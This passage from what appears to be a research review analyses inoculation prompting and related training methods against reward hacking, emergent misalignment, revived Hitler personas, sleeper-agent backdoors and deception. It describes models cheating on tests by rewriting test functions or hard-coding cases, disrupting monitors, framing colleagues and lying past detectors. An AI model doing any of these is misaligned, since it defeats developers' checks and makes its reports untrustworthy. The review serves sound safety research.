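On this evidence, both explanations are partly right. Only the hiding effect explains why relevant requests protect so much better than placebos, and only conditional behaviour explains why capitals disappeared. How much each contributes probably depends on the prompt, the data and the length of training. *Conditional misalignment* found that the behaviour can return under other prompts, which makes it harder to tell how much of it remains in the weights.

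### Reinforcement learning

The small mathematical model predicts that asking for bad behaviour in the prompt is riskier in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, because the request may produce the first examples of cheating for the algorithm to reward.

An open benchmark built around the small model Qwen3-4B illustrates the problem. The model earned rewards for solving programming problems, and a function called run_tests() checked whether its code was correct. A deliberate loophole let the model write its own version of that function and pass automatically. Before training, it tried this in 0.09 per cent of its answers. After 80 to 100 training steps it was usually cheating, and the trained model cheated on 79 per cent of the test problems.

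Each training step used 256 answers, so at the original rate only about one step in five would contain any attempt to cheat. In the small mathematical model, the log-odds of cheating start at about −7. A request that adds 5 would raise the rate to 12 per cent and make the initial push more than a hundred times stronger. The push would be weaker than with no request only if the request added more than 14, which would mean that over 99.9 per cent of answers cheated from the start.

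Requesting cheating during training can still reduce cheating once the request is removed. Suppose that training with and without the request both continue until the model cheats 79 per cent of the time under its own training prompt. If the request still adds 5 to the log-odds of cheating, removing it cuts the rate to about 2.5 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for the model trained without it. The mathematical model predicts that the request will make cheating rise faster during training but leave less of it afterwards, provided that the request keeps its effect.

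In the benchmark, inoculation gave modest and unreliable protection. Some runs cheated little once the researchers removed the request, while others had learned to cheat almost completely. The most protective prompt, which explained the loophole, also harmed the model's programming ability the most. Penalising every answer that an error-free detector flagged as cheating worked much better. Cheating stayed at about zero, and the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Inoculation is therefore more attractive when a developer knows what kind of cheating to expect but can't reliably detect it.

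A second set of experiments tested whether cheating leads to broader misbehaviour. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in its own training environments also became misaligned in unrelated tests, and that inoculation reduced this spread. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the study with open models at the UK AI Security Institute (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They used programming problems that allowed several ways to cheat, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests could fail.

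The researchers trained Olmo-7B six times, changing only the end of the system prompt. The endings in five runs variously asked the model to cheat, allowed cheating, forbade it, called it misaligned, or were neutral, and the sixth run had no added text. The model learned to cheat in every run, and learned fastest when the prompt encouraged cheating. This agrees with the prediction that a request speeds up reinforcement learning. But the researchers recorded cheating with the training prompt in place, so part of the difference comes from the model following the request. The curves don't show how quickly it would have started to cheat with an ordinary prompt.

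On two tests of broader misbehaviour, disrupting a monitoring system and framing a colleague, misalignment was highest after training with inoculation prompts. Golechha and colleagues regard their results as less clear than Anthropic's, and with one run per prompt, the differences could easily be due to chance. Cheating also led to broad misalignment less consistently in their models than in Anthropic's, so inoculation had less to prevent. Their experiment is reason to doubt that the benefit appears in every model, but it doesn't overturn Anthropic's result.

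### Use by developers

Wichers and colleagues researched inoculation in Anthropic's fellows programme, and the company tested the method in environments from its production training. This doesn't establish that Anthropic has used inoculation in a released model. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, describe inoculation as a method for reducing reward hacking in frontier models, the most capable ones, but they don't name a developer or product.

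A developer might try this method because it requires no new training data and no labels for individual examples. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on the main tasks when they added inoculation prompts to data without the unwanted behaviour, so a developer could add a request to a large dataset without first finding the bad examples. The method may still have side effects, because the model trained on harmless Reddit replies became worse at following instructions in general.

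The developer has to know which behaviour to ask for, and the model has to comply. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many requests for bad medical advice or broader misalignment failed to produce either, possibly because the models refused. Its researchers tried ten rewordings and chose the most effective, which asked the model to play a villainous adviser. If the hiding effect is the main mechanism, good safety training before inoculation could make the method less effective.

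Africa and Holmes worry that, because the usual request is in plain English, a user could type something similar and bring the behaviour back. They replaced the request with a new token, trained to have the same effect, and removed the token before deployment. This worked for reward hacking but failed for sycophancy and harassment.

Developers combine safety methods, which could interfere with one another. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tests inoculation together with alignment pretraining, which selects the text for a model's initial training so that the model starts out better aligned. The study used two models with this pretraining and one without, each with 6.9 billion weights. Fine-tuning made all three give misaligned answers 6.6 to 7.3 per cent of the time. With a strong inoculation prompt during fine-tuning, the rate was 0.2 to 0.3 per cent.

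The two methods therefore didn't interfere, but the experiment provides little evidence that they reinforce each other. Alignment pretraining by itself barely changed how much misalignment the fine-tuning caused, so inoculation accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The test of whether inoculation had the same effect on each model allowed differences of up to 3 percentage points, which is large when the whole effect is about 7 points. The very low final rates of misalignment are more convincing evidence that the methods didn't interfere.

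Inoculation prompts also protected these models better than placebo prompts did, and some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was used in testing. If the models had learned the misbehaviour in full and made it conditional on the prompt, the prompt should have brought all of it back.

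## Whether a suppressed behaviour is absent or waiting for a cue

A model that behaves well on ordinary prompts after inoculation may still misbehave on others. Tan and colleagues tested this on models they had trained on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the models had no system prompt, or one describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. It returned under "You are evil", which more or less asks for it. But some of it also returned under "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code", which don't ask for malice and were never used in training. Tan and colleagues concluded that the models had still learned the trait.

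### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

To rule out that odd prompts make any model misbehave, *Conditional misalignment* compares eight copies of GPT-4.1, all inoculated in the same way, with the original GPT-4.1 and with models trained on secure code. Only the inoculated models misbehaved under prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", so the misbehaviour must have come from their training.

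Their second experiment mixed about 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions answered with facts from Adolf Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. When asked for their name in that format, models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that prompt, seven of the ten gave the name at most 1 per cent of the time. With it, the rate was close to 100 per cent, so inoculation had made the behaviour rarer by default and far more reliable when the prompt was present.

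Opposite instructions, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back. Some models never claimed to be Hitler when told "When roleplaying, be funny!", while others trained identically except for the random seed did so 90 per cent of the time. But when the inoculation prompt asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, only very similar prompts revived the persona. Which prompts revive it evidently depends on the wording of the inoculation prompt and partly on chance, so a short list of test prompts could easily miss them.

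The hiding effect predicts that a model should learn less, with or without a cue, if the prompt already makes the training responses likely. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. The inoculation prompt was an instruction to answer trivia wrongly and everything else truthfully and helpfully. After training on answers it had written under that prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned responses to unrelated questions 11.6 per cent of the time when the prompt was present. After training on another model's answers, it did so 21.6 per cent of the time. In two other models, conditional misbehaviour also increased as the training answers became less probable. These results agree with the hiding effect, but 11.6 per cent is still high for a model prompted to be truthful about everything except trivia.

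*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports an extreme case of dependence on the prompt. Its models solved number puzzles and could cheat by altering the test. They cheated almost every time when the prompt contained the training instruction, and almost never without it.

### What any fixed prompt can do

These results suggest a broader objection to the original experiments. If every training example begins with the same text, the model can tie everything it learns to that text, including traits the text doesn't mention. Researchers call this conditionalization. When it happens, wanted and unwanted traits both weaken if the text is absent, so some of the apparent suppression comes from testing the model on a different prompt.

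Proponents of the objection repeated seven setups from the two original inoculation papers. They compared fixed inoculation prompts with irrelevant ones, such as a statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. They also compared them with inoculation prompts reworded in up to several thousand ways. They checked that the irrelevant prompts did not produce the traits in the untrained models. If a constant cue is all that matters, irrelevant prompts should suppress the traits too, and rewording should undo the suppression.

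| Setup | Irrelevant prompt | Fixed inoculation prompt | Reworded inoculation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of writing traits | Suppressed some traits | Suppressed both traits | Restored most of the wanted trait and a little of the unwanted one |
| Spanish and capitals | No suppression | Suppressed both traits | Restored some of both |
| Bad medical advice | One prompt partly reduced broad misalignment | Reduced misalignment | Left only a slight reduction |
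| Insecure code | One prompt reduced misalignment | One of two prompts worked | Left no reduction |
| Reward hacks | Moderate reduction in misalignment | Reduced misalignment | Removed most of the reduction |
| Programming exercises | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Replies on Reddit | Reduced toxicity | Reduced toxicity most, on average | Reduced toxicity |

The results for rewording are the best evidence for the objection. Each version still asked for the unwanted behaviour, so the hiding effect doesn't easily explain why using thousands of versions gave much less protection than using one in the insecure code and reward hacking setups. Grant and colleagues found something similar when they replaced a single request for sycophancy with a random choice of three. But rewording is an imperfect test, because some requests may work only after the model has learned to connect them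 with the behaviour, and constantly changing the wording could slow that learning.

Some inoculation prompts ask for exactly what the training data contain, including the only tested prompt that worked for insecure code. Such a prompt leaves the model almost nothing to learn, so it can look like successful inoculation when it has prevented training altogether.

The replication is also limited, because it used one training run per condition and mostly small models, and it couldn't reproduce the original behaviour in the programming exercises. The researchers think that inoculation acts mainly on the unwanted trait when it works well, but that conditionalization accounts for some of the published effect. They couldn't say how much.

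A later experiment supports the first part of that conclusion. Its training data were entirely in capitals, and half of the responses were also malicious. Training with an irrelevant fact about bananas in the prompt seemed to suppress the malice when researchers tested the model under its default system prompt, but less so under another neutral prompt. Training with a request for malice in the prompt suppressed it under both test prompts. What the training prompt said therefore mattered, though this was a single run on one mixture of traits.

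### Predicting the cues

Similarity in wording does not reliably predict which prompts will revive a suppressed behaviour, as "You write secure code" shows. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) instead recorded the network's hidden state, the numbers in one layer after the model has read the whole prompt and before it writes anything. They then measured how closely the hidden state for each test prompt matched the average for the inoculated training examples.

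They used two sizes of Qwen2.5 and five sets of harmful advice. The smaller inoculated models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 per cent with the inoculation prompt. Other prompts produced rates in between, and the researchers compared their ranking with two measures of similarity. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match:

| Suppressed behaviour | Model size | Correlation with hidden-state similarity | Correlation with text similarity |
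|---|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment | 7 billion weights | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Broad misalignment | 14 billion weights | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals | 7 billion weights | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals | 14 billion weights | 0.92 | −0.19 |

These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the method works, because Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation. Some of the test prompts also asked for bad advice outright, which can produce bad behaviour even in an untrained model. A stricter test would be to predict how much more bad behaviour each prompt elicits from the inoculated model than from the original. The difference between the two measures is still large, especially for capitals. A developer who knows the inoculation prompt could use hidden states to decide which other prompts to test first, although the study doesn't establish that a similar hidden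 state causes the behaviour to return.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, asked which training prompts confine a behaviour. They propose that a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour in every context, and local personas that particular prompts bring out. Training under a prompt close to the default persona should change behaviour everywhere, while training under a distant one should change it mainly under that prompt.

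Researchers trained 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the hidden state from its usual position. After training, they measured how much more often the behaviour appeared under the training prompt than under others. The two measurements had a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B, so distance accounts for about half of the variation in the second measurement in Qwen and about a third in Llama.

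They also directly changed how far the prompted persona was from the model's usual one. First they trained a model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. Then they trained it to reward hack under the mentor prompt. Without the first step, reward hacking was 18.5 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others, but with it the gap disappeared. This suggests that the overlap s, the share of a prompted update that carries over to unprompted behaviour, is larger when a prompt leaves the model close to its usual persona. A request to be malicious moves the model far from that persona, which may be one reason why what it learns under that request doesn't carry over.

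Zhao and colleagues used the same idea to design a penalty for any change in how the model responds without a system prompt. In supervised training on reward hacks, the penalty left cheating at 74 per cent under the training prompt and cut it from 70 to 11 per cent under others, so the model still learned to cheat, but mostly when given the training prompt. In reinforcement learning, where the model had to discover the cheat itself, cheating stayed at or below 0.2 per cent under every prompt they tested, including the training prompt. The penalty probably kept the model from trying the cheat often enough to be rewarded for it. In the same reinforcement learning setup, inoculation reduced cheating without a system prompt only from 42 to 23 per cent on average, and results varied widely between runs.

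### Inoculating part of the data

A developer who can identify some clean examples can use them to teach the model how to behave without the inoculation prompt. In the experiment on capitals and malice, requesting malice only in the malicious half of the examples preserved more of the capitals than requesting it in every example, and suppressed the malice about as well. When the wanted trait was citing sources instead, selective inoculation brought almost no improvement.

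Unwanted traits are harder to isolate when they appear in nearly every example. The Center on Long-Term Risk studied this case with six pairs of traits, such as writing in French and writing in capitals, and models of 7 to 70 billion weights. Only 5 per cent of the examples were clean, which for this pair meant French that was not in all capitals. In a method they call stratified inoculation, the researchers repeated the clean examples until they filled a quarter of the training run and gave them varied prompts that did not request capitals. All other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

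For the French example, an earlier account by the Center on Long-Term Risk lists four kinds of prompt for the clean examples: neutral prompts, unrelated facts (one was about snow leopards), requests for lowercase letters, and instructions to reject the inoculation prompt. The last two matter because they teach the model to use ordinary letters in contexts that closely resemble the inoculation prompt, where capitals might otherwise return.

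On average, stratified inoculation left less of the unwanted trait under prompts that didn't ask for it, and more of the wanted trait, than ordinary inoculation did. Repeating the clean examples helped by itself, but repeating them equally often under the inoculation prompt worked less well than stratified inoculation, so the prompts must account for part of the benefit. Stratified inoculation also reduced broad misalignment in all three setups with harmful advice.

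Mistakenly leaving the inoculation prompt off examples with the unwanted trait brought the trait back under ordinary prompts, because the model was then trained on examples of the trait under those prompts. Adding the inoculation prompt to clean examples by mistake did little harm, though it made the prompt a weaker trigger for the trait. When half of the inoculated responses were clean, the trait appeared about half as often under the inoculation prompt. So a developer who is unsure whether an example shows the trait should add the prompt.

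The researchers created matched clean and contaminated responses for these tests, and real data may be harder to separate. They also used only supervised training. Even with perfect sorting, the method gives the model a clearer rule about when to show the behaviour and doesn't try to remove the behaviour from the weights.

Replacing the request with an invented word does not solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that English synonyms for the word, or instructions negating it, often still elicited misaligned behaviour, though how strongly varied widely between runs.

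*Inoculation Adapters* describes a method that uses no verbal cue. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and later remove. The researchers trained one adapter to produce the unwanted trait, then froze it and attached it while a second adapter learned from the mixed data. They then discarded the first adapter. The basic version of this method suppressed the unwanted trait strongly and left far fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompts did.

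This is useful evidence about the hiding effect, because supplying the trait during training reduced how much of it the model learned, even though there was no special wording for the model to associate with the trait. It is not conclusive, because the first adapter changes the network's internal activity and the second might learn to depend on that change. The basic version also kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did, which would fit some such dependence.

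### Personas from context alone

The experiments above find contexts that reveal what training has stored. Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested how far context alone can shift a model's persona. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, questions and answers based on Hitler's biography, each harmless by itself. With about six of these facts, the model identified as Hitler half the time. As more facts raised that rate above half, its alignment score on five unrelated questions dropped from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score dropped less, from about 91 to 74.

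Context could also make the behaviour conditional. The researchers put tags around the Hitler facts and mixed in an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model answered as Hitler when a question had the tags and stayed closer to normal when it didn't. Moving the tags to the ordinary answers reversed the pattern.

The method failed with facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and birds, although fine-tuning on them had changed models' behaviour broadly in earlier experiments. Berczi and colleagues suggest that context selects a character the model knows well from its training text, and that these facts don't clearly indicate one.

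They then tested whether context could undo a persona already in the weights. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the Hitler facts, then filled its context with ordinary assistant answers, such as that an AI has no physical form and so doesn't wear glasses. When the model had been fine-tuned for two passes through the training data, these answers recovered 68 per cent of the alignment score it had lost. After five passes, they recovered only 14 per cent.

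This looks like entrenchment, but a simpler explanation is possible. The researchers propose that training and context both add to the log-odds of a persona. Before it saw the ordinary answers, the model identified as Hitler 71 per cent of the time after two passes and 99 per cent after five, which correspond to log-odds of 0.9 and 4.6. If the ordinary answers subtract 3 in both cases, the rates fall to 11 and 83 per cent. The same context would then achieve much less against the later model, only because training had pushed that model further. (The recovery figures measure alignment and not identity, so this is only a rough comparison.)

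Adding four or eight ordinary answers to the context made the models from the first two passes more likely to identify as Hitler. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format cued the behaviour the models had learned in training, and that four or eight answers were too few to outweigh it.

A separate model was trained to show the persona only when a question had tags. It then identified as Hitler in 60 per cent of answers to tagged questions. Ordinary answers with the same tags reduced this to zero, but with untagged ordinary answers the rate rose to 72 per cent. If each rate comes from 100 answers, as elsewhere in the study, that rise could be due to chance, so untagged answers may not reinforce the persona. It is much clearer that ordinary answers weakened the persona only when they came with the tags that cued it.

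### When a prompt hides the behaviour during training

The tagged model raises the problem of masking, in which a context hides an unwanted disposition from correction, much as normal development can hide harmful gene variants from selection.

The small mathematical model of prompted training predicts masking when an instruction makes the behaviour rare, because training then has almost no instances of it to correct. Wichers and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which the training prompt includes an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour.

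A direct test would be to train two copies of a model with a known bad disposition, one under an instruction that suppresses the disposition and one without it, and compare them on ordinary prompts. No such experiment seems to have been published, so the evidence on masking is indirect.

Zhao and colleagues did the first half of such a test. They trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and without a system prompt it then accepted every one. With a safety prompt it accepted 26 per cent, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt. The safety prompt therefore hid much of the disposition, which was still in the weights, but they didn't go on to train the model with that prompt in place.

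The 26 per cent figure also shows why some suppression might help. A model that accepts every harmful request never produces a refusal for reinforcement learning to reward, but with the safety prompt it would produce many. Masking should therefore be worst under prompts that suppress a behaviour almost completely.

Other evidence comes from safety training that never includes the cue for the bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* cites work by Hubinger and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. The misbehaviour survived later supervised, reinforcement and adversarial training. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. In both cases, later training failed to correct behaviour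 that seldom appeared in the contexts it covered. But in neither case was an instruction suppressing a general disposition, and the sleeper agents were trained from the start to misbehave only when they saw the trigger.

The experiments in *Conditional misalignment* had mixed results. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on standard questions. With a system prompt to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25 per cent. A small amount of chat was apparently enough to make the model look safe in chat. But when training on insecure code was followed by training on 10,000 ordinary conversations, the rate with the coding prompt was only 0.41 per cent. Correction in one context can therefore carry over very well to another, at least after enough training.

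He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested the opposite of masking by making bad behaviour appear more often during correction. They first trained models to follow hints pointing to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. They then corrected the models with reinforcement learning in which some attempts began partway through a misaligned response, so that the model had to recover. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives little practice at recovering once the model mostly behaves well.

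Before correction, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, changed 70 per cent of its otherwise correct answers to wrong ones when hints suggested them. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this to 6.6 per cent, and a version in which the model practised recovering from bad starts reduced it to 2.0 per cent. The researchers then trained the corrected models further, either on unrelated reasoning problems or on the data that had caused the bad behaviour. In most settings, the behaviour returned least in the models that had practised recovering. The benefit was clearest in models trained on insecure code, whose misbehaviour had no single trigger that a developer could include in the correction data.

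For the hint-following version of Qwen3-4B, supervised training on questions that contained the misleading hints and correct answers held up better than practice at recovering against large amounts of retraining on the original bad data. Like practice at recovering, this training put the model in the situation where it would misbehave and taught it the right response. When a developer knows the cue, including it in the correction data may work better than a more elaborate method.

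## Training on prompted behaviour after the prompt is removed

In most of the experiments so far, the relevant prompt was still in the input when training changed the weights. A developer can also have a model write answers under a prompt, delete the prompt, and then train the model on the answers. In the small mathematical model of prompted training, this pushes unprompted behaviour strongly towards prompted behaviour. Developers can throw away every answer that shows something unwanted, but this precaution can fail.

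### A reward hacker trained on honest answers

ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple programming problems along with the tests its code had to pass. One test in each problem was wrong, so code could pass them all only by treating that case specially. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this. With that prompt, 28 per cent of its answers were hacks.

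The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, picked one that wasn't a hack, and had another language model screen their choices. They checked many by hand and removed two or three hacks that the screening had missed, which left 146 answers without hacks. They trained one copy of the model on these answers with the system prompt still in place and another with it removed, then tested both on new problems of the same kind.

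The copy trained with the prompt in place hacked less than before, as one would expect after training on honest code. The copy trained without it hacked significantly more than before, nearly as often as a model trained only on hacks with the prompt left in.

That last comparison exaggerates the effect, because leaving a request for hacks in the prompt while training on hacks is inoculation prompting, which usually reduces how much a model learns to hack. Training on hacks after removing the prompt is a fairer comparison, and it produced the most hacking. So the filter helped, but not enough to make the training safe.

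The researchers first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model reasoned about a problem and then chose between an honest solution and a special-cased one. Nobody had to judge which answers were hacks in that version, so screening mistakes are unlikely to explain the result. But the researchers have tested only this one kind of task.

### What the filter left behind

The model wrote out its reasoning before its code, and the filter checked only the code. Half of the retained answers mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent pointed out that one was wrong. In one answer, about finding the smallest of three numbers, the model pointed out that the expected result was incorrect, discussed adding a condition to get around it, and then wrote the honest function. The researchers thought seven of ten randomly drawn answers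 looked innocent.

ariana_azarbal and colleagues conclude that training on this reasoning made the model think about hacking more often, and that it sometimes acted on the thought. The small mathematical model misses this because it treats an answer as a single choice between hacking and not hacking. With no hacks in the data, it predicts that hacking can only become rarer.

Splitting the choice into two steps, whether to consider hacking and then whether to hack, fixes the problem. In an invented example, a model considers hacking in 5 per cent of its answers, and it hacks in 60 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. Its overall hacking rate is about 8 per cent. Training on honest code lowers the two hacking rates to 40 and 3 per cent, but the reasoning in the data raises the share of answers that consider hacking to 32 per cent. The overall rate rises to about 15 per cent, although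 every training example was honest. If the model had already considered hacking in 60 per cent of its answers, the same training would have lowered that share to 32 per cent and the overall rate from 38 to 15 per cent.

Something similar happened when the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with.

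The main rival explanation is subliminal learning, through which a student model can pick up a love of owls from a teacher model's lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the data need not mention the trait. The honest code might therefore carry traces of the hacking prompt, whatever the reasoning contained.

In every model tested, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it. GPT-4o-mini had written the answers, and subliminal learning typically works when the teacher and student start from the same model, so it alone should not have caused this difference in the other OpenAI models. The difference was largest in GPT-4o-mini, so subliminal learning may have added to it there.

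A third possibility is that the filter changed the mix of problems. If it mostly removed problems that tend to elicit hacking, the remaining data would show a model talking about hacks where hacks made little sense. Drawing ten answers to each problem makes this less likely, because even such a problem will usually yield at least one honest answer.

The most informative follow-up would be to delete the reasoning and train on the code alone. If hacking still rose, the reasoning couldn't be the only cause.

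### Filtering the actions of an agent

A later experiment on a different task comes close to that follow-up. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic records of an AI agent at work. Each record was a list of tool calls and their results, with no written reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one set in which the agent sometimes did harm, for example by slowing down another program to free up computing power. In a second set, Gemini deleted the harmful steps. In a third, it wrote harmless records from the start. Dixit then measured how often the trained models leaked confidential information in an unrelated scenario:

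| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public examples of tool use | 7.3% |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless records written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful records with the harmful steps deleted | 24.6% |
| Harmful records | 24.9% |

Deleting the harmful steps made almost no difference. There was no written reasoning, so the trait can't have passed through it. The trait also passed from Gemini to a model from another company. Dixit suggests that the remaining steps transmitted it, either through the names and details of the tool calls or through their order, but did not test which.

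More than half of the increase also appeared with Gemini's harmless records, which means much of it has nothing to do with harmful intent. The rest is less certain than it looks in the table, because Dixit's confidence intervals account for chance in the models' answers but not for differences between training runs, and the test used a single prompt. In a separate set of tests, none of the models schemed.

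Subliminal learning can survive careful filtering too. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that a prompted preference for an animal passed to a student in all eight of the paper's new tasks, even after a word filter and GPT-4.1 had screened the data for references to it. The paper also cites a finding that the trait transfers only when the training and test prompts share some context. If so, this is another case where the overlap s matters.

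A developer therefore has reason to distrust everything a model writes under a bad prompt, including the good answers. Filtering out bad outcomes is still necessary, because *Countdown-Code* found that models can learn to hack when even a small fraction of hacks slips into the fine-tuning data. Screening the reasoning as well might help, but a model rewarded for clean reasoning may learn to hack without writing down its plans. Writing the data under a clean prompt seems safer, and in Dixit's experiment that worked much better than deleting the harmful steps.

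### Reversing the swap

Recontextualization means generating answers under one prompt and training on them under another. Later in 2025, the three researchers who ran the perfect-labels experiment worked with six colleagues to test whether it could reduce misbehaviour. Their models wrote answers under either a prompt that discouraged misbehaviour or a neutral one. The researchers scored the answers as usual, then trained the models on them under a more permissive prompt.

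The small mathematical model shows why the direction matters. When a model trains on a set of answers, the average push on θ, the log-odds of misbehaving without a special prompt, is the share of misbehaviour in those answers minus the rate of misbehaviour under the training prompt. Suppose a model misbehaves half the time, a discouraging prompt lowers the log-odds by 3, and a permissive prompt raises them by 3. Suppose also that the reward is flawed, so that picking high-scoring answers multiplies the odds of misbehaviour in the data by 4. The push is then:

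| Prompt when writing answers | Training under discouraging prompt | Training under neutral prompt | Training under permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraging | +0.12 | −0.33 | −0.79 |
| Neutral | +0.75 | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| Permissive | +0.94 | +0.49 | +0.04 |

Training makes misbehaviour rarer only when the training prompt is more permissive than the prompt used to generate the answers. Using the same prompt to generate the answers and train on them makes misbehaviour more common, even if that prompt forbids it.

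The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-4.1-mini. They used tasks with a scoring rule that was easy to game, such as counting keywords, and trained the model on the best-scoring of 50 answers to each. Hacking increased in every run that used the same prompt for generating answers and for training. It decreased when the model generated answers under a prompt that discouraged hacking and was trained on them under one that permitted it. In one case the drop was 0.34 points on a ten-point scale, with no obvious loss of quality. Irrelevant training prompts didn't help, so the meaning of the prompt mattered. A general request to overfit to the scoring rule worked better than a request for the specific cheat, which is useful to developers who can't predict exactly how a model will cheat.

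They also trained GPT-4.1-mini on Python problems in which one of the three visible tests was wrong. Ordinary training raised the share of hacked solutions to up to 33 per cent. When the model wrote answers under an instruction not to hard-code the tests and was then trained on them under an instruction to do anything to pass, about 11 per cent of its solutions were hacks and more than 53 per cent were correct. In a third experiment, where the reward favoured both quality and flattery, recontextualization reduced the flattery and kept the quality.

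The experiment on deception used full reinforcement learning. The rewards depended partly on a lie detector that caught 70 per cent of lies, so an undetected lie received a higher reward than a truthful answer. Ordinary training raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of deception by up to 48.6 percentage points. When the model instead wrote its answers under an instruction to be honest and was trained on them with the instruction removed, the rate fell by 1.7 points.

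Part of that benefit came from how the reinforcement learning algorithm handles a change of prompt. The algorithm compares an answer's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it, and ignores many answers for which the two differ too much. Changing the prompt between writing and training makes the two probabilities differ, so the algorithm learned from fewer answers. The researchers later found that random training prompts, or an artificial version of the same effect, worked about as well in this experiment. They now recommend a different way of making the comparison. The other experiments didn't use this algorithm, so they are better evidence that the content of the prompts matters.

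Recontextualization has drawbacks. When the lie detector caught 95 per cent of lies, ordinary training cut deception from 11.2 to 4.4 per cent, while recontextualization cut it only to 6.0 per cent and gave a slightly lower true reward. So it is mildly harmful if the reward was already sound. It can also make models worse at following instructions: in the flattery experiment, scores on a test of precise instructions were about 2 points lower than after ordinary training. This is unsurprising, since the method shows the model many examples of an instruction to misbehave followed by good behaviour. Misbehaviour also becomes harder to produce on request, which a developer may or may not want.

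The biggest open question is whether the protection lasts. In the example above, the reward adds 1.4 to the log-odds of misbehaviour in the data, and the method works because the log-odds under the two prompts differ by 6. In a real network that gap can shrink, because training on careful answers under a permissive prompt teaches the model to behave the same way under both. If the gap fell below 1.4, the model would start learning to misbehave. The researchers raise a similar concern about long training runs. They haven't seen this happen, but their reinforcement learning lasted only about 300 steps.

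### Context distillation

Developers use context distillation to make a model keep a prompted behaviour after the prompt is removed. They have used it to give models a helpful, honest and harmless persona. In the traditional method, a teacher model is given the context and writes answers, and a student model is trained to reproduce them without the context. The student is trained only on the teacher's text, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

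Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write the answers instead. At each token, the teacher reads the context and everything the student has written so far, and gives its own probabilities for what should come next. Training then reduces the average over all positions of

Σ student's probability × log (student's probability / teacher's probability)

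where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. This quantity, called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree and large when the student favours tokens that the teacher considers unlikely.

The contexts included prompts for answering medical questions and for spotting harmful content. They also included notes that a model had written for itself after attempting maths problems or a game called Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes. These are the percentages of correct answers or games won:

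| Task and model | No context | With context | Traditional distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 20.2 | 22.9 | 26.5 |
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Harmful content, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

Both kinds of student did better than a model with the context in its prompt. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the extra problems the students saw in training. For maths and the game, they saved a copy of the student every two steps and reported the one with the highest test score, which inflates the trained models' scores. On-policy distillation did less damage to other abilities than the traditional method, but it was much less stable when the teacher's weights changed along with the student's. On Sokoban, a puzzle game, accuracy was 18.8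 per cent with a changing teacher and 53.9 per cent with a fixed one.

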